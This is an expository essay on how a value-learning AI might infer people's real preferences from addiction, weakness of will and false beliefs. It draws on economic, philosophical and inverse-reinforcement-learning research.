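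Smokers cutting down before an expected tax increase isn't evidence that they follow through on their plans. Present-biased smokers also cut down when they expect to smoke less later, because past and future cigarettes make each other more attractive. Models with and without present bias differ in how strongly people react to a tax one month away compared with two months away, but the estimated effect for all the months together was only 2.3 times its standard error, too imprecise to split by month. Gruber and Köszegi acknowledge that they haven't proved that smokers are inconsistent.

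The models differ sharply, though, on what would be good for smokers. If the addiction is rational, the smoker has already taken the harm to himself into account, and a tax should cover only the harm to other people. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that a pack costs the smoker $30.45 in lost life, about 100 times the usual estimates of what it costs everyone else. They calculated this by valuing a year of life at $99,110 and assuming that smokers die 6.1 years early.

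They then assumed a mild bias, in which people give everything after the current month 90% of its full weight. The smoker therefore ignores about $3 of the harm from each pack. The best tax is less than $3, because a smoker who foresees his weakness already smokes a bit less to make things easier for his later self. With d at 0.6 and a plausible strength of habit, their formula gives a tax of $1.70, and they think the tax should be at least about a dollar. The formula gives zero if there is no present bias.

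Two models that predict nearly the same cigarette sales give different answers about whether smokers would benefit from a tax of a dollar or more. The same difficulty of separating biases from values arises here in a real market, where it affects tax policy.

Gruber and Köszegi had to choose which of the smoker's preferences to count, and they chose the long-run ones. They argue that these are the preferences he would use if he voted today on a tax that started tomorrow. They also prove that a small tax would make each of the smoker's successive selves better off by that self's own standards, so their conclusion depends less on which preferences they count.

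### Wanting without liking

In both models, a person who lights a cigarette at least prefers it at that moment. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, drop this assumption too. They propose that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that past use makes people sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that addicts know this and try to manage it.

In their model, a person is always in either a cold mode or a hot mode. In the cold mode he does what he prefers, which may include using. In the hot mode he uses whether he prefers to or not. Both a long history of use and surroundings such as a bar make the hot mode more likely.

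*From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) describes a series of experiments in which researchers gave animals, often monkeys, a signal followed a few seconds later by a reward. At first the animals' dopamine system fired when the reward came. With practice it fired at the signal instead, and more strongly for bigger rewards, so the dopamine response seems to work as a forecast of pleasure. Addictive drugs set off dopamine directly, regardless of how much pleasure they give, so the forecast ends up far too high and the person experiences it as a craving.

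The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the impulse "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", and argue that the brain produces them separately. Much of the evidence comes from rats, whose faces show whether they like a taste. According to Bernheim and Rangel's summary, neither stimulating nor suppressing the dopamine system changed how much rats liked sweet and sour tastes, and rats still showed normal liking after massive damage to it. Injecting amphetamine into a part of the brain that receives dopamine signals made rats want a reward more but not like it more. Amphetamine and nicotine users given dopamine blockers reported as much pleasure from the drug as before.

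How much of this applies to human addicts is debatable. The study with drug users supports the claim that pleasure doesn't depend on dopamine, but it doesn't show that cravings make people act against their preferences. Rats with unlimited cocaine ignore food and sex until they die, while even severely addicted people sometimes abstain for long periods. Only about 15% of people who try cocaine become addicted within ten years. Becker and Murphy cite research in which even small changes in state liquor taxes had a large effect on deaths from cirrhosis, which suggests that heavy drinkers, or people about to become them, respond to prices.

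Bernheim and Rangel's model is consistent with most of this. They think people are better than rats at overriding an impulse, and in their model someone in the cold mode can respond to a price by staying away from bars. But a model that allows for both free and compelled use can fit a lot of behaviour, so although the brain research makes compelled use plausible, it doesn't show how common it is.

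A Boltzmann learner infers a gap of 2.2 in favour of smoking when a smoker smokes on 90 days out of 100. Suppose he met a strong cue on 85 of the 100 days and smoked every time, and smoked on 5 of the other 15. If the cues put him in the hot mode, those 85 days provide no evidence about his preferences. The remaining 15 give a gap of ln(5/10), or about −0.7, which favours not smoking. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.5, but its sign is right.

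If the learner doesn't know which days had cues, it can't tell how much of a man's smoking is choice and how much is craving. If he smokes on 90% of days, he may always be calm and choose to smoke nine times out of ten, or cravings may take over on 90% of days and he never smokes otherwise.

Observing an addict in new surroundings can help a learner, but this evidence is open to interpretation too. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often than other young male addicts of the time. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the veterans met fewer familiar triggers at home. Becker and Murphy had earlier cited the same veterans as an example of people whose demand for drugs rose under temporary stress. On either explanation, a learner that had observed a soldier only in Vietnam would have been badly wrong about what he wanted at home.

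### Is a craving an interest or a malfunction?

In another account, the psychologist George Ainslie describes addiction as a conflict between a person's successive interests. A smoker has a long-range interest in his health and a short-range interest in the next cigarette. With hyperbolic discounting, the short-range interest is stronger whenever a cigarette is close enough. He can protect his long-range interest with personal rules. If he sees tonight's cigarette as a precedent for every later night, he is choosing between a lifetime of smoking and a lifetime without it, and he may prefer the second even during a craving.

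Becker and Murphy reject accounts in which different personalities fight for control, because their model treats a person's present and future behaviour as parts of one plan. Bernheim and Rangel also reject these accounts, because they see the forecasting system and conscious reasoning as two ways of predicting the same experiences, rather than two selves with different preferences. In their view, drugs break the forecasting system.

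The disagreement changes how a learner should treat the evidence. If a craving is a mistaken forecast, the learner can ignore it. If a craving is an interest, the smoker really wants the cigarette for ten minutes, and the learner has to decide how much weight to give that against a decade of wanting to quit. Ainslie's version seems harder to dismiss for smoking, because the cigarette often does bring some pleasure or relief.

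### What addicts do when offered a way out

Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, such as nicotine patches, which make it less unpleasant not to smoke, from self-control devices, which make smoking more unpleasant. In one study of such a device, people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above their daily limit. A rational addict might well buy patches, but he has no reason to tear up dollar bills.

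Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a device of this kind with a bank in the Philippines. The bank's marketers recruited 2,000 smokers in the street and offered a contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. Anyone who signed had to deposit at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and couldn't withdraw anything for six months. Most could have a collector pick up further deposits every week. After six months, they took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back, and if they failed, the bank gave it to charity.

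Only 83 people, or 11%, signed. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. The researchers gave everyone a surprise test at 12 months, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was about 9% to 15%. The ranges depend on how you count people who didn't take the test, and the effect is only about twice its standard error. Two of the researchers had roles at stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts.

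Of the 83 signers, 54 failed at six months and lost their money, and only 14 of the 29 who passed then also passed at 12 months. A learner that counted only cigarettes would barely distinguish the signers who failed from smokers who are happy to smoke, even though the signers had staked money on quitting.

A learner also shouldn't treat every signature as a wish to quit. One man told the researchers that he had signed up partly to save for his wife's cancer medicine. And a learner can infer almost nothing from someone not signing. Before the offer, 72.5% of the smokers said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives. The share was 85.5% among those who signed and 72.3% among those who didn't. People may turn down a contract because they distrust the bank, or because they are naive and expect to quit without it.

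What people say is useful evidence about their wishes but predicts their behavior poorly. Gruber and Köszegi report that 56% of American high school seniors who smoked said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. A learner that judged smokers' sincerity by whether they quit would conclude that the ones who expected to quit never meant it.

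Relapses are informative mainly because of their timing. In 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day, but fewer than 5% lasted more than three months. Bernheim and Rangel point out that many addicts relapse after the worst of the withdrawal is over, sometimes years later. Such late relapses are hard to explain with a model in which a stock of past use drives the desire. If 60% of the stock fades every month, practically nothing is left after a year.

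One woman in the Philippines passed the six-month test and stayed off cigarettes for a year, then started again and now smokes about 20 a day. She works in a go-go bar, where people constantly offer her cigarettes. The bar seems a simpler explanation for her relapse than the one Becker and Murphy could give, that a stressful event had raised her demand again. But repeated failure to quit doesn't prove compulsion. Gruber and Köszegi concede that a consistent person might keep trying in case quitting turns out to be easy this time, though they doubt that smokers would learn so slowly.

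### Users who mean it

The same surveys imply that 30% of American smokers, and about 27% of those offered the contract in the Philippines, expressed no wish to quit. Some may have been in denial, but it would be odd to assume they all were. Bernheim and Rangel accept that many people use addictive substances in a controlled way, and that even addicts sometimes use because they want to. An assistant that treated every growing habit as a compulsion would also wrongly intervene in habits people want, such as jogging.

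Seeking treatment isn't always a sign of wanting to stop either. Bernheim and Rangel mention experienced users who enter detox because a break from the drug will make the next high stronger. A learner that took any demand for treatment as a rejection of the drug would wrongly conclude that these people want to quit.

People's values may also really change. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that many addicts recover naturally, but that Bernheim and Rangel's model doesn't explicitly consider how. The paper proposes that use becomes less rewarding as people grow older, while their control over cravings improves. If so, someone who quits smoking at 45 may have been content to smoke at 25, and a learner shouldn't reinterpret those 20 years as a long struggle.

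### Verdict on the three treatments

A learner that treats human error as random noise concludes that the addict wants the addiction. Adding Becker and Murphy's stock of past use to its model would improve its predictions, especially about price changes and habits that build up slowly. But it would still infer that a lifetime of smoking was worth it, and its better predictions would make the mistake harder to notice.

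An agency-based learner still favors the explanation that a smoker has a mixed goal of smoking when tempted and planning for health otherwise. Cravings also drive people with addictions to look for the drug as well as take it, and the learner would count their skill at finding it as evidence that they value it.

An explicit-bias learner does best, provided that it includes willing users among its hypotheses and doesn't rely on counting cigarettes. The useful evidence comes from situations where willing and compelled smokers would behave differently:

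| Situation | Willing smoker | Compelled smoker |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary evening in a bar | Smokes | Smokes |
| A calm day with no cues nearby | Often still smokes | Smokes much less |
| Ordering groceries for next month | Includes cigarettes | Leaves them out |
| Offer of a deposit he loses if he smokes | Almost always refuses | Sometimes accepts |

No single row is enough to show whether an addict wants the addiction. For example, a willing smoker might choose differently on the calm day because he has a cold. Present bias and cues also lead to similar behavior in most rows, so the learner may infer that a man would rather not smoke but not why he smokes. The reason could still matter, since Bernheim and Rangel warn that taxes can backfire in their model. If a man in the hot mode buys cigarettes at any price, a tax may only make him poorer, whereas someone who is merely present-biased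 might smoke less.

An assistant could avoid much of the guesswork by asking each man, on a calm afternoon, what it should do if he tells it at midnight to order cigarettes. The smoker who regrets smoking might ask it to wait until morning. His neighbour, who has thought about the risks and likes smoking anyway, would tell it to order them. Either man could change his instruction at any time, but the change would take effect the next day.

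## What does a learner infer when people act against their own better judgement?

A smoker who asks his assistant in the afternoon not to order cigarettes at midnight expects to want them then, even though he thinks he would be better off without them. Philosophers call it akrasia, or weakness of will, when someone freely and intentionally does one thing while judging that another would be better overall.

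Akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, requires neither a craving nor a delayed reward. Suppose a manager blames Tom in a meeting for a mistake he didn't make. Ruth knows this and thinks she should say so, but stays silent. Speaking up would help Tom and embarrass her within the same minute, so present bias can't explain her silence. She is also able to speak up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) includes J. L. Austin's example of a diner who takes two portions of a dessert that contains one for each guest, without snatching or losing control. Austin remarks that people often give in "with calm and even with finesse".

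If Ruth stays silent in 8 of 10 such meetings, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that she prefers silence by ln(8/2), or about 1.4 points.

### Where is her real preference?

The philosopher R. M. Hare would have agreed with the learner's inference. He held that if someone could do a thing and doesn't, he never genuinely judged that he ought to do it. He thought apparent exceptions are people who are psychologically unable to act, or who say "I ought to" but mean only that other people would say they ought to. Some people surely fit these descriptions, but Austin's diner doesn't seem to.

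Donald Davidson, writing in 1970, thought akrasia was real but saw why people deny it. Three claims all look true:

- If Ruth judges that speaking would be better, she wants to speak more than she wants to stay silent.
- If she wants to speak more and believes she is free to, she will speak, provided she intentionally does either.
- Ruth judges that speaking would be better, and intentionally stays silent.

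Together these claims seem to contradict each other. Davidson resolves this by arguing that Ruth judges only that her reasons, taken together, favour speaking. She never reaches the unconditional conclusion that speaking is better, much as a detective may think the evidence points to a suspect without concluding that he did it. On this account, her silence reveals what she wanted more at that moment, but not what she thinks she has most reason to do.

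Many philosophers think Davidson conceded too little. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is drinking wine even though he says he thinks it would be best, full stop, to abstain. Alfred Mele explains such cases by saying that the strength of a desire can fail to match how highly the person rates its object. If so, a utility function fitted to behaviour measures how strongly a person's desires move them, which isn't the same as what they value.

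Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is giving up a resolution, an intention formed to withstand the reluctance you expect to feel later, rather than acting against your better judgement. Suppose Ruth resolved on Monday to defend Tom, but persuaded herself during Tuesday's meeting that it was none of her business and said nothing. Her judgement and her action now agree, so she isn't akratic, but Holton would call her weak-willed. A learner that asked her on Tuesday would get a sincere but misleading answer. Monday's resolution is better evidence here, but it wouldn't always be, because people also make silly resolutions, such as Holton's example of going without water for two days just to see what it feels like. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May later tested how ordinary people use the phrase, and concluded that several factors affect it and that Holton's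 earlier account wasn't quite right.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 approach is to ask which of her desires Ruth sides with. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Ruth wants both to help Tom and to avoid a scene, and she wants the desire to help to win. Frankfurt contrasts people like her with the "wanton", who, as lecture notes from Pomona College explain, can have conflicting desires but has no preference about which of them wins. In a wanton's case, a learner could find out all there is to know by counting silences. But Ruth could stay silent in exactly the same meetings as a wanton, so the count would not show which desire she wants to win.

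### Planners, doers and the price of temptation

Economists have built similar divisions into formal models. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model divides a person into a planner and a doer. The planner can't act and can only change the doer's utility function. Ruth might do this by promising Tom beforehand that she will defend him, which would make staying silent feel worse.

In Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's model of 2001, a tempting option can make you worse off even if you turn it down, because turning it down takes self-control. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, generalises both models. System 1 is fast and automatic, system 2 is slow and deliberate, and each has its own rewards, r₁ and r₂. The person chooses the action a with the highest value of

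V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

where a* is the action that system 1 favours. The last term is the cost of overriding it, and ψ sets how high that cost is.

Peysakhovich's example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut scores 1 for system 1 and −1 for system 2, and the kale scores 0 and 1. Eating the donut is therefore worth −1 and eating the kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the dieter eats kale only if ψ is at most 2. The same calculation, which uses no discount rate, describes Ruth if silence replaces the donut and speaking replaces the kale.

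The formula also gives a value to the menu itself. If the menu has no donut, there is nothing to override, and the kale is worth the full 1 point:

| Dieter | Eats, when both are on offer | Value with both | Value with kale only | Would pay to remove the donut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempted (ψ = 0) | Kale | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tempted but resists (ψ = 1.5) | Kale | −0.5 | 1 | Up to 1.5 |
| Tempted and gives in (ψ = 3) | Donut | −1 | 1 | Up to 2 |
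| Really prefers donuts (system 2 scores swapped) | Donut | 1 | −1 | Would pay up to 2 to keep it |

A learner that sees only what people eat can't distinguish the top two rows from each other, or the bottom two. It can distinguish all four by what people would pay to avoid. Avoidance is strong evidence of temptation, as it was for the diner who took the long way round to the cafe. The second row goes beyond the present-bias model, in which a person who knows she will resist a temptation has no reason to pay to avoid it.

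But the opposite inference is risky. Suppose tomorrow's lunch includes a donut and the dieter can pay today to add kale. If ψ is above 2, he knows he would eat the donut anyway, so he doesn't pay. A learner could easily conclude that he doesn't care about his diet.

### Learning from a dual-system person

Peysakhovich tested inverse reinforcement learning on simulated people of this kind. They walk around a small grid containing a donut and a kale smoothie until they reach one of them. He set ψ to 5 and the per-step discount factors to 0.99 for system 2 and 0.6 for system 1.

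Because system 1 discounts so steeply, temptation weakens with distance. When the dieter makes a single choice t steps ahead, he picks kale if ψ is at most 2 × (0.99/0.6)^t. That limit is 2 at zero steps, 3.3 at one step and about 5.4 at two steps, so with ψ at 5 he gives in to the donut at zero or one step but picks kale from two or more steps away. In the grid, the simulated people who start in the corner walk around the donut to the kale.

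How far a person stays from the donut depends on whether system 1 anticipates that system 2 will overrule it. If it doesn't, they incur a penalty for resisting as long as the donut remains reachable, so they stay far away from it. If it does, they pass one step away. Peysakhovich finds the version without foresight more plausible, but says only experiments could settle the question.

He then generated 50 slightly noisy walks for each version, starting from squares all over the grid, and fitted three learners to them. One assumed a rational person with a single reward function. The other two assumed a dual-system person, but only one of them assumed that system 1 foresees being overruled. He gave all three the true discount factors.

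The rational learner inferred that both versions of the dieter like donuts, because dieters who start near the donut eat it. An assistant relying on this inference would give the dieter a donut rather than nothing, which would lower his system 2 reward from 0 to −1. Peysakhovich offers this as an example of a harmful intervention, but didn't simulate one or measure the loss. It counts as a loss only if system 2's rewards are the dieter's true utility, which Peysakhovich assumes. Economists dispute whether people have a true inner self of this sort.

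The adapted algorithm still searches for the rewards that make the observed walks most probable, but it has separate rewards for each system and includes the penalty for overriding system 1 when it predicts each step. With the right version of the model, it correctly inferred that the donut is good for system 1 and bad for system 2. A learner that wrongly assumed foresight got the order of preferences right, but one that wrongly assumed no foresight did as badly as the learner that assumed people were rational. Even in this tiny world, ordinary search methods got stuck on poor answers, and Peysakhovich had to use a slower one.

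The method works because the two systems discount differently. Choices with distant consequences depend almost entirely on system 2, while choices with near consequences depend on both. But this doesn't help with Ruth's silences, because her embarrassment and Tom's relief arrive together. Her silences reveal only the combined score r₂ + ψr₁, so the learner can't infer how much of it is fear. It would need other evidence, such as Ruth asking the chair before the meeting to call on her by name.

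### A person as a committee

Two systems may be too few to model a person. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017), a short pseudonymous post that its writer calls a half-formed idea, proposes a person made of three subagents, each with its own ranking of outcomes. If at least two of them rank the same option first, the person takes it. Otherwise the person chooses at random.

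Such a person can go round in circles. Suppose Ruth's three rankings are as follows, from best to worst:

- Fairness: speak up, email the manager later, say nothing, nod along
- Comfort: email, say nothing, nod along, speak up
- Caution: say nothing, nod along, speak up, email (which people can forward)

Given a choice between nodding along and speaking, she nods along, because comfort and caution favour nodding and only fairness favours speaking. She would speak rather than email, and email rather than say nothing. A learner that sees these three choices and assumes her preferences are consistent will infer that she likes nodding along best and saying nothing least. Yet comfort, caution and fairness all rank saying nothing above nodding along. orthonormal suggests a test for such cases: if every subagent prefers X to Y, a value learner shouldn't bring about Y when it could have brought about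 X. This learner fails the test because it would choose nodding along over saying nothing.

In an online discussion of Kosoy's approach, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had asked her a related question about what her method would infer from a committee of several people. He thought the right answer was the result of some bargain among the members, and doubted that asking which preferences the committee satisfies most effectively would find it.

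Kosoy replied that if the members cooperate efficiently, so that no other joint policy would help one of them without hurting another, their policy maximises some weighted average of their utilities. A learner could then recover roughly that average. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a library is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben, a pool is worth 0 to Ann and 10 to Ben, and building a small version of both is worth 6 to each of them. If they choose the small versions, Ann's weight in the average must be between 40% and 60%.

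This compromise may not stay fair. If an AI can build a library worth 20 to Ann and nothing to Ben, the library's weighted average is at least 8, which is more than 6, so the AI builds it and Ben gets nothing. The outcome is still efficient. Kosoy acknowledged that Nash bargaining, a standard rule for fair division, doesn't carry over when new options appear, and said she wasn't sure how serious a flaw this was.

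Christiano objected that almost no real committee is efficient. If Ann and Ben deadlock and keep a car park worth 1 to each of them, no weighting of their preferences explains the choice, because the small library and pool are better for both. A learner that assumes the committee is rational has to infer that it likes car parks. Christiano couldn't see how to recover the fair bargain from such decisions, except by working out what the committee would conclude on reflection.

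Kosoy thought that a good enough method would do this implicitly, and that an irrational person is no different in principle from an irrational committee. Her example is a patient who starts out 90% confident in homeopathy. Without time to think, he takes the homeopathic pill even after seeing a trial that favours conventional medicine, but when he has time to work out what the trial implies, he takes the conventional one. Even if he mostly chooses homeopathy, a learner that models his limited thinking infers that he wants whichever pill works. She acknowledged that fitting someone's goals and their flawed reasoning together risks overfitting, and that she had no complete answer.

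The example works because thinking changes what the patient does. Ruth has already thought it through, and she still stays silent. Christiano's approach of predicting what she would conclude on reflection seems better for her, because it doesn't rely on her acting on that conclusion.

### Should her judgement outrank her silence?

A learner that took people's word for what they value would get Ruth's case right but others wrong, because Hare was right that people sometimes say "I ought to" only out of deference to convention. Suppose 90% of people who wanted to speak up say afterwards that they should have, and so do 60% of those who were content to stay silent. Ruth's saying it then multiplies the odds that she wanted to speak by only 1.5. If half of those who wanted to speak go to the manager the next morning to clear Tom's name, and only 5% of the others do, her going is stronger evidence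 and multiplies the odds by 10.

People also adjust their judgements to excuse themselves, as Ruth did on Tuesday. The philosopher Alison McIntyre argues that giving in while staying clear-headed about your reasons is usually better than giving in and rationalising it. A learner that trusted every stated judgement would see a problem only in the person who stayed clear-headed.

A sincere judgement can be wrong too. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. His judgement rests on the property rights of Jim's owner and leaves out his affection for Jim. In Nomy Arpaly's example, Emily has always thought she should get a PhD in chemistry and discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement, but she has very good reasons to quit. "An agent's best judgment is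 just another belief," Arpaly writes. Defenders of the traditional view reply that ignoring your own conclusion is a fault in reasoning even if things turn out well. They may be right about rationality, but an assistant that held Emily to her judgement would keep her in the wrong career.

A learner should count a person's stated judgement as evidence of their preferences, and usually as better evidence than an action that goes against it, such as eating a donut or keeping silent. But the learner also has to estimate whether the judgement would survive information and reflection. Huck Finn's judgement that he should turn Jim in, for example, probably wouldn't.

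### Verdict on the three treatments

A noise-based learner reads akrasia as preference, and in Peysakhovich's grid even the true discount factors didn't help.

An agency-based learner gives some credit for staying far away from a donut, since that takes planning. But Ruth achieves the simple goal "speak up except in meetings" very well, so it would score higher than "treat colleagues fairly", as the mixed goal did for the smoker. Kosoy's argument about committees helps only if the parts of a person already cooperate efficiently, and in akrasia they don't.

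An explicit-bias learner can infer people's preferences correctly if its model of the conflict is close to the truth and it sees what people avoid as well as what they choose. The direct evidence for this is one set of simulations with two snacks. The learner also has to assume which side of the conflict reflects the person's preferences. Peysakhovich chooses system 2, which works for the dieter but would treat Huck's loyalty to Jim as the temptation.

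## How do false beliefs turn into false values?

Ruth stays silent although she knows that Tom did nothing wrong, whereas many people choose badly simply because they have the facts wrong. They usually disown such a choice once they learn the facts, so a false belief ought to be the easiest error for a value learner to handle. But a learner that leaves beliefs out of its model can misread a false belief as badly as it misreads a craving.

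A choice depends on what someone wants and on what they think each option will lead to. The learner sees only the choice, so it can't work out what someone wants without assuming something about what they think will happen.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a patient can take homeopathic pills or conventional medicine. He thinks the pills have a 0.9 probability of curing him and the medicine 0.5, but the true probabilities are 0.05 and 0.8. If a cure is worth 1 point to him, he expects 0.9 points from the pills and 0.5 from the medicine, so he takes the pills. If a learner assumes he knows the true probabilities, it calculates that he gave up an expected 0.8 points for 0.05. To explain his choice, it has to infer that he values taking homeopathic pills for their own sake, at more than 0.75 points.

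A Boltzmann learner gives this supposed liking an exact value. With β = 5, the patient takes the pills about 88% of the time because he thinks they are 0.4 points better. The learner infers the 0.4 from the 88% and adds it to the 0.75, so the pills seem to be worth 1.15 points to him apart from any cure. An assistant relying on this estimate would keep giving him homeopathic pills even if somebody invented a medicine that always worked, because the pills would score 1.2 points and the medicine 1.

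Some learners score only outcomes, so they cannot represent a liking for pills. Such a learner has to attribute the 0.4 points entirely to the value of a cure. Since the pills lower the probability of a cure by 0.75, it infers that a cure is worth about −0.53 points and that the patient therefore wants to stay ill.

More observations of the same choice don't help, because all three explanations predict 88%. Other choices can separate them. The table shows how often each kind of patient would choose the homeopathic pills:

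| Choice | Wants a cure, thinks the pills work | Knows the odds, likes the pills | Knows the odds, wants to stay ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills or medicine for an ordinary illness | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| The same choice when the illness matters twice as much | 98% | 15% | 98% |
| A free homeopathic pill when he is well | 50% | Nearly 100% | 50% |
| Pills or medicine after he has read the trials and accepted them | 2% | 88% | 88% |

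The last row is the most useful, because telling the patient the facts helps him and tests the learner's theory at the same time.

A false belief misleads the learner only if it changes what the person does. Hong and colleagues simulated people moving through small grids where 30% of moves went astray, and had them underestimate this risk. The error in the inferred rewards tracked how far their behaviour departed from the learner's model more closely than how wrong their beliefs were. A patient who thinks a medicine works 95% of the time, when it works 80% of the time, still takes it, so his mistake has little effect on what the learner infers.

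### Time to think

In Kosoy's example from her exchange with Christiano, a patient takes a homeopathic pill when he is rushed but a conventional one when he has time to work out what a trial implies. If he is rushed nine times out of ten, a learner that counts his choices will conclude that he prefers homeopathic pills. Kosoy's learner instead interprets each choice based on what he had worked out when he made it. The goal "take whichever pill works" then explains all his choices, while "take homeopathic pills" explains only the rushed ones.

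The example assumes that the trial is reliable, that the patient realises this when he thinks about it, and that thinking changes his beliefs but not his preferences. It also assumes that the learner knows which choices the patient made after thinking. These assumptions fit someone who grabs a familiar remedy at the chemist's, but not someone who has used homeopathy for 20 years and has a ready explanation for every trial that went against it.

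### Searching for goals and beliefs together

ADAM, Kosoy's measure of agency, infers a person's goal and starting beliefs together. It represents the beliefs as a programming language and treats worlds with a short description in that language as likely from the start. A world where homeopathy works would have a short description in the patient's language.

Coin-flip scoring, which earlier gave the smoker a spurious goal, shows what the extra search adds. Suppose the patient takes homeopathic pills for 9 illnesses out of 10. He also makes 10 other choices that affect his health, such as whether to see the dentist, and gets all of them right. Before the penalty for length, the scores are:

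| Explanation | Choices it fits | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to stay ill, knows the odds | 9 of 20 | 0.4 |
| Wants health, knows the odds | 11 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Wants health and likes homeopathic pills, knows the odds | 19 of 20 | 15.6 |
| Wants health, thinks homeopathy works | 19 of 20 | 15.6 |

A value learner that assumes people's beliefs are correct can't explain a patient's use of homeopathic pills by a false belief that they work, so it wrongly infers that he likes taking them. A learner that also infers beliefs finds that both explanations fit equally well, until it sees more varied behavior. Suppose the patient turns down the pills when he is well, insists on them when he is seriously ill, and gives them to his sick daughter. The belief that homeopathy works predicts all of this, while the liking for pills needs a new clause for each observation, which makes the inferred goal longer.

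In the smoker example, the spurious goal fitted better than the correct one. Here the correct explanation fits as well as the spurious one and is shorter, so the length penalty favours it.

The joint search is harder, though, because many combinations of beliefs and goals lead to the same choices. An assistant that infers only the product of probability and utility, as Kosoy suggests, can predict whether the woman will carry her umbrella, but it can't use better information to help her. Suppose it has a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 20%, and carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 4 points. If getting wet would lower it by 10 points, the umbrella prevents an expected loss of 2, so she should leave it at home. If getting wet would lower it by 50, the umbrella prevents an expected loss of 10, so she should take it.

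*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes that an AI is aligned when it pursues the user's utility according to the user's own beliefs. To the objection that people would want an AI to know better than they do, Kosoy replies that an AI that starts from the user's beliefs and then sees more evidence will make better decisions. For example, an assistant could start with a patient's trust in homeopathy, read every trial and end up recommending medicine. This fails if the patient's starting beliefs are so firm that no trial could change them.

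### Methods that infer beliefs

The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum model how people infer beliefs and desires from each other's actions, in an approach called Bayesian theory of mind. In 2011 they found that people who watch someone act inefficiently tend to think the person planned sensibly from mistaken beliefs about the surroundings, rather than made random errors (summarised in Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026, *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*).

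*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula of this type. Leaving out changes in the surroundings, it is roughly

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(beliefs) × P(each action | beliefs, goal)

The observer lists the combinations of goals and beliefs, gives each a weight, and multiplies that weight by the probability of each action it sees under that combination. Suppose a man sets off for a distant shop. He may want milk from anywhere or prefer the distant shop, and he may think the nearer shop is open or closed. The four combinations start with equal weights, and an action has a probability of 0.9 when it suits a combination and 0.1 when it doesn't. After he sets off, three combinations are equally likely, at 32% each. The fourth, that he wants milk from anywhere and thinks the nearer shop is open, drops to 4%. On the way he notices that the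 nearer shop is open and goes in. The probability that he wanted milk from anywhere and had thought the nearer shop was closed rises to 75%.

The paper then assumes that the person being watched knows the surroundings perfectly and the observer doesn't. That makes the calculation easier but removes false beliefs from the model.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models people's false beliefs about how the controls of a task work. Its method assumes that people act almost optimally given those beliefs. It first uses tasks with known goals to find the mistaken beliefs that best explain people's actions. It can then use those beliefs to infer people's goals in new tasks.

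They tested the idea on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares who had mixed up the buttons, so that "left" might move them down. A standard learner couldn't infer what these users wanted, but one that first worked out how they had mixed up the buttons could. Working this out is much easier with several known tasks, because with only one, the learner can explain any behaviour by assuming the user thinks every button leads to the target. A rival method that inferred goals and controls at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

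In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which players tend to misjudge gravity. The learner inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then calculated where each button press would have taken the craft in the slower game, and chose the action that would take it there in the real one. With this help, players landed far more often and crashed far less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

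The players' beliefs may not have been the problem. Perhaps they knew how fast the craft was falling but couldn't react quickly enough. They managed only 18 actions a minute without help and 84 with it, and the assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that someone who understands the real physics may still plan with a simplified version of it. Whether the players misunderstood the physics hardly matters for landing the craft, but it would matter to an assistant deciding whether to explain the physics to them.

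A similar method could work for the patient if he had a task with a known goal, such as being paid for each correct guess about which patients in a trial will recover. If he picks the people who took homeopathic pills, he believes the pills work. If he picks the people who took medicine but still takes homeopathic pills himself, he likes something else about them.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to infer rewards and beliefs together from ratings, without assuming known goals. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner that skips the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know that it gets stuck gives it a low rating, but would have given it a high one if they had known.

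In one simulation, the rater believed that the robot's "up" and "down" were swapped. Two learners that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite of the rater's real preferences, much as the outcome-only learner did with the patient. On a measure of distance from the true rewards, they scored about 27 and 23. Gong and Zhang's method scored 12, which is closer but still inaccurate.

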